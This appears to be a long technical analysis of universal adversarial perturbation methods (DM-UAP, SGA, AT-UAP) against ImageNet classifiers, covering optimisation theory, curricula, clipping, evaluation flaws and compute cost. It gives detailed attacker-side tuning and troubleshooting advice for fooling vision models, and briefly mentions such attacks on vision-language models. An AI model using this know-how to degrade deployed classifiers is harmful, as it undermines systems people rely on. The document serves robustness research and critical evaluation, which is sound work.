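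A control that used random weight moves of the same length as DM-UAP's would have the same weakness as the AT-UAP control, because a random move of length 1 would hardly change VGG16. The noise in *LGV* is nearly 60 times as large per weight as DM-UAP's default move. Even at ρ = 16, the largest radius Zhang and colleagues tested, the average change per weight on VGG16 is less than a third of the *LGV* noise. A useful experiment would test random moves at both DM-UAP's default size and the *LGV* size, drawing a new move for each minibatch and leaving the image step unchanged.

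It would also need to match the length of the move in each layer. About three quarters of VGG16's weights are in its first fully connected layer, so noise spread evenly over all the weights would fall mostly there, while DM-UAP's gradient steps may concentrate elsewhere. If random moves of either size matched DM-UAP's fooling ratios, an attacker could skip the ten weight gradients, which are nearly half of the gradients the algorithm calculates for each update of δ.

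## The outer step: updating the perturbation against a changing target

DM-UAP discards the moved model and images after every update of δ, so each update uses a different model. Progress on one minibatch can therefore be lost on the next.

### Why successive gradients conflict

SPGD already has to combine gradients that disagree, because different images push the same pixel in different directions. Suppose each image's gradient is a common part g plus an independent random part whose squared length averages s². Averaging over B images divides the random part's squared length by B. The cosine similarity between the gradients of two successive minibatches is then roughly

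‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + s²/B)

If s² is 250 times ‖g‖², the similarity between successive gradients is 0.04 for minibatches of 10 images, 0.5 for 250 and 0.8 for 1,000. At 0.04, the gradients are almost perpendicular, and most of each update is noise.

Moving the weights adds variation to the gradients that averaging over the images in a minibatch doesn't remove, because those images all share one moved model and its peculiarities affect all their gradients. The attacker has to average over several minibatches, each with its own moved model, to cancel out these effects.

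Moving the images causes a different problem if the loss is cross-entropy. The derivative of this loss with respect to the label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the label. An inner step that raises p from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore cuts the image's influence on the update about a hundredfold. Sign steps and Adam restore the overall size of the update, but not the balance between images. The update may then mostly follow the few images on which the inner step worked least well. This matters most early in the run, when δ is too weak to bring the probabilities down. The logit loss avoids the problem because its derivative doesn't depend on p.

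The objective also changes as DM-UAP enlarges the neighbourhoods after each pass, so convergence results for a fixed objective don't cover the full run. For example, *Off the Rails* (2026), which attacks the planning systems of self-driving cars, gives a convergence guarantee for using Adam to find one perturbation for many driving scenes, but it assumes that the average loss is smooth and fixed.

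### The gradient when the inner step leaves out δ

For a minibatch of B images, the attacker wants to raise

F(δ) = (1/B) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ* + δ; θ*), yᵢ)

A change in δ could affect F directly, or by changing the moved weights θ* or the moved images xᵢ*. The chain rule has a term for each:

dF/dδ = ∂F/∂δ + (∂F/∂θ*)(dθ*/dδ) + Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ*)(dxᵢ*/dδ)

DM-UAP's inner steps never use δ, so dθ*/dδ and dxᵢ*/dδ are zero and only the first term remains. A program can treat the moved weights and images as constants and still get the exact gradient of F. This is true even if the ten inner steps stop far from the minimum, because the point they reach still doesn't depend on δ.

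The same reasoning covers AT-UAP's algorithm, but not the objective that Li and colleagues state for it, where dxᵢ*/dδ is generally not zero.

### Danskin's theorem when the opponent responds

Let u stand for whatever the opponent controls, U for its permitted choices, and L(δ, u) for the resulting average loss. Against an opponent that responds to δ, the attacker wants to raise the guaranteed loss

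φ(δ) = min over u in U of L(δ, u)

Danskin's theorem gives the slope of φ under three conditions:

- U is closed and bounded.
- L is continuous, and for every u it has a gradient with respect to δ.
- This gradient varies continuously with δ and u together.

If δ moves in a direction d, φ then changes at the rate

min over u* in U*(δ) of ⟨d, ∇L(δ, u*)⟩

Here U*(δ) is the set of the opponent's best responses to δ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ. If there is only one best response, u*, then φ has an ordinary gradient equal to ∇L(δ, u*). The attacker can find u*, hold it constant and differentiate, as DM-UAP does with its moved weights. A small change in δ also shifts the best response, but near the minimum that shift has almost no effect on the loss.

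When several responses tie, following the gradient at one of them can lower the guaranteed loss. Suppose δ has two entries and two moved models, A and B, give the same lowest loss, with gradients (3, 1) on A and (−2, 1) on B. A small step along (3, 1) raises the loss on A by 10 times the step size but lowers it on B by 5 times the step size. The opponent then chooses B, so the guaranteed loss falls. A small step along (0, 1) would have raised the loss on both.

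In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) identified this error in the defender's version of the problem. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any exact inner solution gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. Even with a smooth loss, this requires the exact solution to be unique. Cevher (2023) gives a counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. The function |z| is the largest value of uz for u between −1 and 1. At z = 0 every u ties, and choosing u = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent would lower z, even though |z| rises in both directions.

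The proposed remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), combines the gradients from several inner solutions. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it searches for the best set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In the two-model example, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give (0, 1), the direction that helps against both models.

The practical benefit is less clear. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. PGD still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, and the researchers could not explain why. Cevher, a coauthor, writes in the slides that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice.

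Ties between best responses cause trouble only because the inner and outer steps push the loss in opposite directions. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) describes a case where both steps lower the loss. The gradient at any one of the tied responses is then safe to use, because lowering the loss at that response also lowers the minimum.

Neural networks also may not meet the theorem's other requirements. ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, create kinks in the loss where it has no gradient. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires at least one exact inner solution, which a few gradient steps on a deep network can't guarantee.

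The same paper shows that a wrong inner solution can produce a zero gradient and stop the outer step. This could happen to a UAP attack that caps the loss on each image at 9. Suppose the opponent's search stops at a response where an image's loss is 12, although another response would bring it down to 4. The capped loss is flat above 9, so the image contributes nothing to the update, even though the opponent could still restore its label.

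A weaker claim holds when the inner solution is only approximate. Where the loss is smooth, a small enough step along a nonzero gradient raises the loss against the response the opponent found, though perhaps not against other responses in the neighbourhood.

Wang and colleagues penalize uneven image weights, so when γ > 0 the opponent has exactly one best response to each δ. If the opponent instead changes the network's weights or the images themselves, a tester could run the inner search from several random starting points and combine the gradients, as DDi does.

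### Enlarging the neighbourhoods gradually

If the opponent is too strong at the start, δ may never begin to improve. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for using a curriculum, and Zhang and colleagues adopt a simple linear one. In pass t of T, the radii are

ρₜ = tρ/T and rₜ = tr/T

With their settings of T = 20, minibatches of 125, ρ = 1 and r = 32, the schedule runs as follows.

| Pass | Weight radius ρₜ | Image radius rₜ | Total updates, 10,000 images | Total updates, 500 images |
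|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 80 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 8 | 400 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 16 | 800 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 32 | 1,600 | 80 |

The radii reach their default values only in the last pass. Averaged over the run, ρₜ is 0.525 and rₜ is 16.8, about half the defaults, so the opponent is typically weaker than it would be at the default radii.

The columns for 500 images assume that the other settings stay the same, so only four updates use the full radii. With sign steps of one grey level, a pixel value of δ needs 20 updates to move from −10 to +10, so four updates could do little to correct a pattern that suited the smaller neighbourhoods. An attacker with 500 images could keep each radius for 20 rounds through the images, which would restore the total of 1,600 updates.

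Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without the curriculum, using 500 images and maximum radii of ρ = 4 and r = 32. They kept the curriculum in DM-UAP, but they show the comparison only as a chart without printed values, so the size of any gain is hard to judge. The weight radius ρ was also four times its default of 1. A curriculum probably matters more with a larger neighbourhood, so the test may overstate how much the curriculum helps at the default radius.

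The curriculum also lowers the average radius, which could help regardless of the order. One could check this by comparing the curriculum with constant radii of 2.1 and 16.8, the averages in this test, and with a schedule that uses the same radii in reverse, from large to small. If either did as well as the curriculum, the gain would not come from starting with a small radius.

AT-UAP's curriculum is much shorter. Li and colleagues use it only without photographs, because with photographs the image radius is just 4. Their printed formula for the radius uses the perturbation budget of 10 as the upper limit, which can't be right because the schedule starts at 14. With the intended maximum of 20, the radius at update i of 1,000 is

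min(14 + 0.12i, 20)

This reaches 20 after only 50 updates, so AT-UAP starts at 70% of the full radius and trains at full strength for 95% of the run. DM-UAP starts at 5% and reaches full strength only in the last pass. AT-UAP's good results without photographs are therefore weak evidence for a slow schedule like DM-UAP's. *TRM-UAP* (2023), which also needs no real photographs, uses a curriculum too, but to learn from varied artificial images.

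An objective can also become harder too quickly in methods without neighbourhoods. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) raises the penalty on an image each time the shared perturbation fails to fool the model on that image, and never lowers the penalty. According to the paper, overly aggressive penalties can destabilise the optimisation.

### Adam instead of sign steps

AT-UAP and DM-UAP both update δ with Adam and then clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε. Adam keeps two running averages for each entry, one of its gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. An entry moves by about one learning rate per update if its gradient keeps the same sign, but hardly moves if the sign keeps changing.

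Adam also retains some information about gradient size. In the example from Liu and colleagues, an entry has gradients of 0.70 and then −0.01, so the two sign steps cancel. With its usual settings, Adam moves the entry up by one learning rate and then by another 0.66 of the learning rate, because the small negative gradient barely changes the running average.

However, the published comparisons show little difference between the two rules. On the fixed CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, the two rules gave accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. Ordinary gradient steps with momentum, which keep a running average of gradients but don't rescale it, did slightly better than both, reducing accuracy to 13.08%.

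Their universal adversarial training is closer to DM-UAP's situation, because the weights change while δ is being learned. Networks trained against a δ updated with Adam kept 91.6% accuracy under a new UAP, and those trained against a δ updated with sign steps kept 91.8%. This comparison is indirect because it measures the defence, not the attack, but a much weaker attack would probably have produced a less robust network. A changing model alone therefore doesn't seem to make Adam necessary.

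Adam's memory could even be a disadvantage with a curriculum. At the usual settings, its average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, which is most of a 1,600-update run. If larger neighbourhoods make the gradients smaller, Adam will divide them by an average that still reflects the larger gradients of earlier passes, so its steps will shrink as the opponent reaches full strength.

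The learning rate can also be interpreted only relative to a pixel scale. Li and colleagues use 0.5 without photographs and 0.005 with them. On a scale of 0 to 255, steps of 0.005 would usually move an entry by at most about 5 grey levels in 1,000 updates, only half the budget. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same rate is about 1.3 grey levels per update, which is much more plausible.

### Adding up gradients before taking the sign

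Liu and colleagues' method, SGA, keeps the sign step but uses a more reliable gradient. They argue that with small minibatches, successive gradients point in different directions, so the sign steps cancel. They call this gradient vanishing, although the gradients themselves needn't be small. With large minibatches, they argue, the gradient is stable but δ tends to settle on a narrow peak of the loss, where a slightly different image or model gives a much lower loss.

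Their evidence comes from varying the minibatch size. Larger minibatches made successive gradients more similar, and the average fooling ratio over five models rose at first, then fell when the minibatches became very large. The rise fits their account of small minibatches, but the fall is harder to interpret because larger minibatches also meant fewer updates. Twenty passes through 10,000 images give 800 updates with minibatches of 250 but only 80 with minibatches of 2,500, so the search may have stopped too early when the minibatches were very large.

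SGA makes each update of δ in four steps.

1. Draw a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of δ.
2. Draw a small batch from it, calculate the gradient at the temporary copy, and add this gradient to a running sum.
3. Move the temporary copy by one sign step, clip it to the budget, and return to step 2. On VGG16, the small batches have 10 images and the method repeats this 100 times.
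4. Discard the temporary copy. Move δ itself by one sign step, using the sign of the summed gradients, and clip it.

Twenty steps in one direction are enough to move a pixel value in the temporary copy from one limit to the other, so the sum reflects the slope of the loss over a wide region, not just at the current δ. That should favour broad regions of high loss over narrow peaks.

On VGG16, SGA processes four times as many image gradients as SPGD and took 73 minutes compared with 25, so part of its advantage might come from the extra computation. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the final temporary copy as the new δ instead of summing the gradients. This uses the same number of gradients as SGA but gave clearly worse results. In their supplement, they found the same on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet152.

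The table shows Liu and colleagues' results, averaged over five surrogates. The transfer column gives the average over the 20 pairs in which surrogate and target differ. Liu and colleagues took the AT-UAP figures from Li and colleagues' paper.

| Method | White-box fooling ratio | Transfer fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 92.8% | 56.1% |
| SPGD with momentum | 95.2% | 58.6% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 62.0% |
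| SGA with momentum | 95.9% | 63.9% |
| AT-UAP | 94.9% | 60.4% |

With momentum added, SPGD matched AT-UAP in the white-box setting without using an opponent. AT-UAP transferred about 2 points better than SPGD with momentum, but SGA, which trains against a fixed model, transferred better than both. The loss functions and batch sizes differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of AT-UAP's image step. But it shows that a better outer step can bring gains as large as those reported for moving the images. A fair test of a min-max method therefore needs a baseline with an equally good outer step.

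The results with GoogLeNet as the surrogate are the best evidence for the narrow-peak explanation. SGA and SPGD had almost the same white-box fooling ratio, 90.64% and 90.70%, but SGA's solution was less specific to the surrogate. It fooled the other four models on 69.3% of images on average, compared with 63.0% for SPGD.

With only 500 images, SGA raised the average white-box fooling ratio from 62.98% to 78.60%, and the ratio on ResNet152 from 23.44% to 52.12%. At 250 images per batch, 20 passes allow only 40 updates of δ, so each update that cancels an earlier one is a serious loss. Much of the gain may come from reducing these cancellations.

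An attacker could combine the two approaches by summing the gradients from several moved models before each update of δ. This would average out the peculiarities of individual moved models, which a larger minibatch can't do. With four minibatches, each with its own moved weights and images, an update would take 84 gradients instead of DM-UAP's 21, so the same total number of gradients would allow 400 updates instead of 1,600.

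### Clipping the perturbation to fit every image

An image file can't store pixel values below 0 or above 255, so an attack has to clip the perturbed image to that range. Jin and colleagues show that clipping δ itself to fit each training image causes problems.

A perturbation δ is permitted for an image x if it is within the budget and keeps x + δ in the valid range. Suppose ε = 10 and a pixel has the value 3 in image A and 252 in image B. The pixel can change by −3 to 10 in image A and by −10 to 3 in image B, so only changes from −3 to 3 are permitted for both. If the pixel is fully black in one image and fully white in another, the only change permitted for both is zero.

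Jin and colleagues prove that if an algorithm clips δ for each image in turn to keep the perturbed pixel values in the valid range, and δ converges, then the final δ must satisfy this constraint for every training image. This is because the algorithm keeps returning to each image, and δ satisfies that image's constraint after every return. In a large set of photographs, many pixels will be nearly black in some image and nearly white in another, so the final δ must be close to zero at those pixels. If a run stops after a fixed number of updates, before δ converges, δ may be much larger, but each clip still undoes some of the run's progress.

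Their alternative is a single fixed range for each entry of δ, which they call the expected constraint. They average the lower and upper limits separately over all the images. In the example, the range is −6.5 to 6.5. If 5% of images were black at a pixel and the rest had values between 10 and 245, the range would be −9.5 to 10, almost the full budget.

A perturbation within this range will still exceed some images' limits, so the attacker has to clip those images when applying it. Jin and colleagues prove that the probability of this clipping removing ϱ or more from a single entry is at most exp(−2ϱ²/ε²). The bound is loose. It allows clipping to remove at least half the budget from that entry on up to 61% of images, but this should happen much less often with photographs that have few black or white areas.

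Their full method also adds noise to each update:

δ ← δ + η∇L + √(2η/β) W

Here η is the learning rate, W is standard Gaussian noise, and a larger β means less noise. The method then clips δ to the expected constraint. The noise mainly supports a bound on how well δ transfers to new images. It might also help δ leave a narrow peak, as the randomness of small batches does. But the formula uses the raw gradient, which worked much worse than sign steps when Shafahi and colleagues used it without momentum.

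The published algorithms for DM-UAP and Shafahi and colleagues' method don't clip δ to fit each image, although Jin and colleagues list both among the methods that do. Equation 8 in the DM-UAP paper limits δ only to the range from −ε to ε, and Shafahi and colleagues project δ only onto the budget. AT-UAP's formula does the same. Released code might contain a clip that the paper leaves out, so it is worth checking how the code handles the pixel range. Clipping x + δ before passing it to the network is safe as long as the code doesn't write the clipped difference back into δ.

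### Signs of a failing outer step

The training loss is an unreliable measure of progress, because it can fall when the neighbourhoods grow even if δ is improving. After each pass, a tester should measure the fooling ratio on a fixed set of held-out images with the original model. The cosine similarity between successive gradients and the distribution of the entries of δ are also worth recording.

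| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Successive gradients have a similarity near zero, and most entries of δ stay small | Updates cancel each other | Momentum, larger minibatches or SGA |
| The fooling ratio is still rising in the last pass | Too few updates, especially with 500 images | More rounds at each radius |
| The fooling ratio falls when the radii grow and doesn't recover | The curriculum is too fast or the final neighbourhood too large | A slower schedule or smaller maximum radii |
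| δ does well against moved models but poorly against the original | The moved models differ too much from the original | A smaller ρ, then a smaller r |
| The average loss rises but the fooling ratio doesn't | A few images dominate the loss | A ceiling on each image's loss, or the logit loss |
| The fooling ratio is high on training images and low on held-out ones | δ fits the training sample too closely | More images |
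| White-box results are good but transfer is poor | δ may be on a narrow peak, or the target may differ too much | SGA, then a different surrogate |
| Entries of δ are near zero where training images are often black or white | The program clips δ to fit each image | Clip δ only to the budget, and clip x + δ separately |
| A responding opponent leaves many images with zero gradient | The inner search stops at poor responses | More inner steps or several starting points |

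Several of these causes can produce similar fooling ratios, so it helps to run SPGD with momentum on the same images for the same number of updates to tell them apart. If that baseline also does poorly, the problem is probably the data, the loss or the number of updates. If only the min-max version does poorly, the neighbourhoods and their schedule are the first things to change.

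## Reading the results: fooling ratios, comparisons and cost

Zhang and colleagues present DM-UAP as an improvement on SGA, the strongest earlier method, especially when the attacker has few images. Their results support that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that moving the weights and images causes the improvement, because DM-UAP and SGA also differ in other ways.

### The test and the white-box results

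The main test uses five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152. Each serves in turn as the surrogate. The attacker computes δ from either 10,000 or 500 training images, with ε = 10/255, and measures its fooling ratio on all five networks. Each method therefore gets 25 fooling ratios, five white-box and 20 transfer.

With 10,000 images, DM-UAP's white-box fooling ratio averages 95.92%, compared with 94.98% for SGA. DM-UAP leaves 4.08% of predictions unchanged, about a fifth fewer than SGA's 5.02%. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error on each network's figure is about 0.1 points, so the choice of test images can't explain the difference.

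DM-UAP's white-box lead depends on the choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues also ran SGA with momentum, which averaged 95.93% on the same five networks. That is marginally higher than DM-UAP's average, so SGA with momentum must beat DM-UAP on at least one of the five. This is the fairer comparison because DM-UAP updates δ with Adam, which has a form of momentum built in.

Zhang and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for SGA computed and tested on GoogLeNet, 90.64% in the white-box comparison and 88.46% in the transfer comparison. The first is exactly what Liu and colleagues reported for SGA without momentum, so it may come from their paper and the second from a new run. The white-box average uses the higher figure, which reduces DM-UAP's lead there. The gap suggests that two runs of the same attack on the same network can differ by more than 2 points, over twice DM-UAP's average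 white-box lead.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, which would show whether a lead of 0.94 points is larger than the variation between runs. In the AT-UAP experiments, the standard deviation over five runs on ResNet152 was 0.29 points. If every network and method varied by that much, the difference between two five-network averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 points, and a 0.94-point lead would be convincing, but it would not be if runs differed by 2 points.

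### Transfer with 10,000 images

With 10,000 images, DM-UAP's average gain over SGA in the transfer comparison is about 2.8 points. Other experimental choices can shift the average by a similar amount or far more. Every row below except the first comes from Liu and colleagues, who used the same five networks and trained δ against a fixed model.

| Change | Effect on the average transfer fooling ratio |
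|---|---|
| DM-UAP instead of SGA | About +2.8 points |
| Adding momentum to SGA | +2.0 |
| Adding momentum to SPGD | +2.5 |
| Logit loss instead of cross-entropy in SPGD | +1.4 |
| Leaving out the two pairs that join VGG16 and VGG19 | −3.4 |
| GoogLeNet instead of AlexNet as the surrogate | +20.6 |

The last two rows use SGA with momentum, and the last one counts only the three targets that both surrogates share.

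Momentum alone would recover most of DM-UAP's gain over plain SGA. The remaining gain is around one point, which is small enough that confirming it would take repeated runs.

The choice of loss has a small effect on average but a large one for some pairs of source and target models. An SPGD perturbation that Liu and colleagues computed on VGG16 fooled GoogLeNet on 54.12% of images with the logit loss and 44.97% with cross-entropy. A paper that used the logit loss for its own method and cross-entropy for the baseline could therefore report a nine-point gain on that pair that came only from the loss.

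VGG16 and VGG19 have nearly the same architecture, and SGA with momentum transfers between them at about 95%. They account for only two of the 20 transfer pairs but raise the average from 60.5% to 63.9%. The other 18 pairs are a better guide to how an attack performs on an unfamiliar network.

The choice of surrogate matters most, far more than the choice between the older and newer methods. With SGA and momentum, a perturbation computed on GoogLeNet fooled VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152 on 74.9% of images on average, while one computed on AlexNet fooled them on 54.4%.

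Fooling ratios are also a less precise guide to accuracy in the transfer setting than in the white-box setting. VGG16 misclassifies about 29% of clean validation images. If a transferred perturbation has a fooling ratio of 45% on VGG16, it could turn a right label into a wrong one on anywhere between 16% and 45% of all images. The exact share depends on how many of the changed labels were already wrong. Images that the network gets wrong often lie near a decision boundary, where a weak perturbation can change their labels. At a fooling ratio of 96% this uncertainty matters less, because almost all images change label, whether or not the original label was right.

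### The 12.108% headline

In the DM-UAP abstract, Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 12.108% over the best earlier method when the attacker has 500 images. They average each perturbation's fooling ratio over all five networks, subtract SGA's average, and take the mean of the differences over the five surrogates. The gain is therefore in percentage points, and it varies widely between surrogates.

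The table compares them with white-box fooling ratios that Liu and colleagues measured for three other methods, also with 500 images. GAP, a 2018 method, trains a neural network to produce the perturbation instead of adjusting the pixels directly.

| Surrogate | GAP, white-box | SPGD, white-box | SGA, white-box | DM-UAP's average gain over SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.89% | 92.35% | 94.03% | 7.45 points |
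| GoogLeNet | 57.07% | 41.68% | 68.33% | 14.56 |
| VGG16 | 70.40% | 81.70% | 89.83% | 6.17 |
| VGG19 | 65.89% | 75.74% | 88.70% | 6.01 |
| ResNet152 | 47.58% | 23.44% | 52.12% | 26.35 |

ResNet152 accounts for 44% of the total gain. Without it, the mean gain falls to 8.5 points, and the median of all five is 7.45. Each average includes the surrogate itself, so the headline figure mixes white-box and transfer results. The gain across the 20 transfer pairs alone is about 11.5 points, which implies an average white-box gain of about 14.5.

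These gains are still large, with the smallest at 6 points. Random variation is unlikely to explain all five, although results could vary noticeably between samples of 500 images, because each sample leaves out at least half of the 1,000 classes. It is harder to explain why the gain shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.8 when the attacker has more images.

One explanation is that perturbing the weights and images makes up for missing data, as Zhang and colleagues intend. Another is that the older methods stop too early with so few images, which favours any method that does more computation per update, whether or not it includes an opponent.

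The ResNet152 results favour the second explanation, at least in part. With 500 images, SPGD's white-box fooling ratio on this network was only 18.87% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 23.44% in Liu and colleagues', while GAP reached 47.58%. With 10,000 images, SPGD beats GAP by 90.75% to 67.76%. So 500 images contain enough information for a much better perturbation than SPGD finds from them, and SPGD can find strong perturbations on this network when it makes more updates. DM-UAP gains most on the two networks where the baselines had the most room for improvement.

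### What differs besides the inner steps

DM-UAP differs from SGA in at least four ways at once: it moves the weights and images, updates δ with Adam instead of sign steps, uses smaller batches and computes more gradients.

DM-UAP takes considerably more computation than SGA. At the settings that Zhang and colleagues list for DM-UAP, 500 images give 80 updates of δ, and each update takes 21 gradients on a batch of 125. That is 210,000 units, where a unit is one gradient for one image. Liu and colleagues use batches of 250 for SGA, which give 40 updates. Each update processes 1,000 images in small batches on VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152, for a total of 40,000 units, and 500 images on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, for a total of 20,000. If Zhang and colleagues kept these settings when they ran SGA, DM-UAP made twice as many updates and did five to ten times as much gradient computation.

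SGA's settings raise another difficulty. Liu and colleagues use small batches of one image for AlexNet, two for GoogLeNet and ten for the other three networks. Their published tests of batch size assume the full set of 10,000 images. The best small-batch size and number of passes could be quite different with 500 images, and an attacker who had only 500 would adjust them.

The best evidence for the inner steps comes from Zhang and colleagues' test of their order, which included a version without them. If the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, comparing against this version avoids the other differences between DM-UAP and SGA. But the comparison doesn't control for computation, and it covers only white-box results, so it can't show how much of the transfer gain comes from the inner steps.

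A matched test would start from DM-UAP's own code with both radii set to zero. It would use the same 500 images, labels, loss, batch size and optimiser, and run in two versions:

- The first makes 80 updates, the same number as DM-UAP. It shows what the inner steps add to each update.
- The second makes 1,680 updates, or 420 passes through the images, which takes as many gradients as DM-UAP's full run. It shows whether the inner steps are a better use of those gradients than simply training for longer.

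Longer training could overfit δ to the 500 images, so the tester should save δ at intervals and choose among the saved versions using a separate set of training images. Choosing on the validation images would leak test information into the choice. The learning rate also needs care, because a rate that suits 80 updates may be too large for 1,680. SGA with momentum should get the same number of gradient computations. Repeating everything on five or more random draws of 500 images would provide the missing measure of how much the results vary between draws.

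If the long run on the fixed model closed most of the gap, DM-UAP's advantage with few images would come mainly from extra optimisation. If it levelled off well below DM-UAP, that would be good evidence that the moved weights and images help δ generalise. The long run probably wouldn't close the gap completely, because extra passes didn't make up for a small sample in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments.

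### Ensembles and transformers

Zhang and colleagues also apply DM-UAP to an ensemble of two surrogates. An ensemble attack averages the losses of several models, so δ has to work on all of them at once. This is the obvious alternative to moving the weights, because it also exposes δ to more than one model, and the additional model is a real one rather than a copy with altered weights.

Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble without an opponent by running SGA with momentum on AlexNet and VGG16 together. Compared with VGG16 alone, the ensemble raised the fooling ratio from 55.8% to 66.8% on GoogLeNet and from 49.0% to 52.4% on ResNet152. On VGG19 the fooling ratio fell from 94.2% to 90.0%, presumably because δ no longer fitted the VGG design so closely. The ensemble computes gradients on two models instead of one, a modest increase compared with DM-UAP's 20 extra gradients per update. A test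 of DM-UAP's value for transfer should therefore include a plain ensemble with the same amount of computation.

Liu and colleagues report an average of 77.1% for this attack over six networks, but two of the six are the surrogates. The average is 68.0% on the four networks that the attacker didn't use. Adding surrogates to an ensemble can raise the reported average even if transfer doesn't improve, because each added surrogate turns a transfer result into a white-box result.

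The tests with vision transformers as surrogates address a different limitation. The five networks in the main test date from 2012 to 2015, so results on them alone would be weak evidence about newer classifiers. They also build features from small neighbouring regions, whereas a transformer splits the image into patches and lets each patch use information from the others.

A fair comparison on transformers requires tuning the baseline, SGA, for them. Liu and colleagues give no transformer settings for SGA, and their best small-batch size varied tenfold among convolutional networks. DM-UAP's radii may also need new values. If a paper tunes the radii for transformers but leaves SGA at its old settings, part of DM-UAP's gain will come from the tuning.

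### Diffusion purification needs a clean control

Zhang and colleagues test the perturbations against three defences. The results for diffusion purification are the hardest to interpret. This defence adds random noise to an incoming image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise and, ideally, the adversarial pattern with it. Against this defence, the three attacks in the comparison have fooling ratios of 37.8%, 37.8% and 39.7%.

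After purification, more than a third of predictions still change under every attack. Purification can cause some of these changes itself, because it redraws the fine detail of a photograph, which can change a prediction even if the photograph contained no perturbation. The fooling ratio counts such a change as a success for the attacker. Two attacks have the same score and a third is within 2 points of them, as one would expect if purification caused most of the changes.

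Zhang and colleagues give no result for purified clean images, so the attacks' own contribution is unknown, and the printed row could describe a defence that nearly works or one that mostly fails. If purification alone changes 36% of predictions, the attacks would add only 1.8, 1.8 and 3.7 points, and the best would be about twice as effective as the others. If purification changes 10%, they would add 27.8, 27.8 and 29.7 points, and the three would be almost equally effective.

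The missing control takes one extra run, in which the tester purifies the clean images and counts how many labels change. Because purification is random, the tester should also purify each clean image twice and count how often the two resulting labels disagree. The attack's effect is then how much more often the labels disagree between a purified clean image and a purified perturbed one than between two purifications of the same clean image. Measuring accuracy on the true labels would also show how much the defence lowers accuracy on clean images and how many correct predictions it saves under attack.

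The precision of a fooling ratio also depends on the number of test images, and researchers often purify only a subset because purification is slow. With 1,000 images, each ratio would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a lead of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. With all 50,000, the standard error would be about 0.2 points.

### Cost

Zhang and colleagues timed four methods on VGG16. The gradient counts in the table are per-image totals for 10,000 images and 20 passes, at each method's usual settings. AT-UAP follows a different training schedule, so the table gives only its time.

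| Method | Time | Per-image gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 28 minutes | 200,000 |
| AT-UAP | 73 minutes | – |
| SGA | 89 minutes | 800,000 |
| DM-UAP | 141 minutes | 4,200,000 |

DM-UAP takes five times as long as SPGD but computes 21 times as many gradients. A fixed overhead of about 22 minutes per run, for example from loading images, would account for the mismatch. SGA is slow for the number of gradients it computes, probably because a graphics processor handles batches of ten images inefficiently.

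The comparison therefore depends heavily on how equal computation is defined. In DM-UAP's 141 minutes, SGA could make about 32 passes instead of 20, and it could make 105 if it computed as many gradients as DM-UAP. A careful paper would report both running time and gradient count, because time depends on the hardware and the code, while gradient counts don't reflect how well a method uses the hardware.

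A 141-minute run is easily manageable for someone testing a single classifier, since the finished perturbation takes almost no computation to apply. Searching for good values of ρ and r takes much longer. A grid of five values for each, repeated with three random seeds, would take 75 runs, or about a week on one machine. Memory is a more serious obstacle for large models. DM-UAP used about 20 gigabytes on VGG16, and it has to store the original weights, the moved weights and the gradient for the weights. For a model with seven billion weights at full precision, each of these takes 28 gigabytes.

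Zhang and colleagues suggest updating only some of the weights in large models, which would reduce the memory needed for gradients and for a second copy of the weights. If the chosen weights are all in the last few layers, the weight steps also take less computation, because the program doesn't need to carry the gradient back through the earlier layers. The image steps would still need the gradient all the way back to the pixels. It is also unclear whether updating only some weights would work as well as updating all of them, since changes to the last layers don't alter the early visual features, which δ also exploits.

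### What later work has done with the idea

Two papers from 2026 show how other researchers have treated DM-UAP. *LymphNode* (2026) uses a universal perturbation to protect a model by disabling it for anyone without permission to use it. It cites DM-UAP and SGA as advanced attacks but builds on an older method that needs no data. It argues that attacks designed to transfer typically need extensive training data, whereas a model's owner only has to disable that one known model. DM-UAP's results with 500 images weaken only the point about data.

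Jin and colleagues report that their noisy method has a better white-box "transferability gap" than existing algorithms, among which they list DM-UAP. The gap compares the loss on known and unseen images, so a small gap means that δ performs consistently, but not necessarily well. A perturbation of zero would have no expected gap and wouldn't change any predictions, so the result doesn't show which method gives the stronger attack.

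Much of the 2026 work on universal perturbations has moved from image classifiers to models that combine images and text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) learns one image perturbation and one word substitution that together make a model mismatch pictures and captions. In *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues attribute poor transfer to objectives that treat images and text alike, and propose one that gives them different roles. Both papers try to improve transfer through the design of the attack's objective rather than by changing the surrogate's weights.

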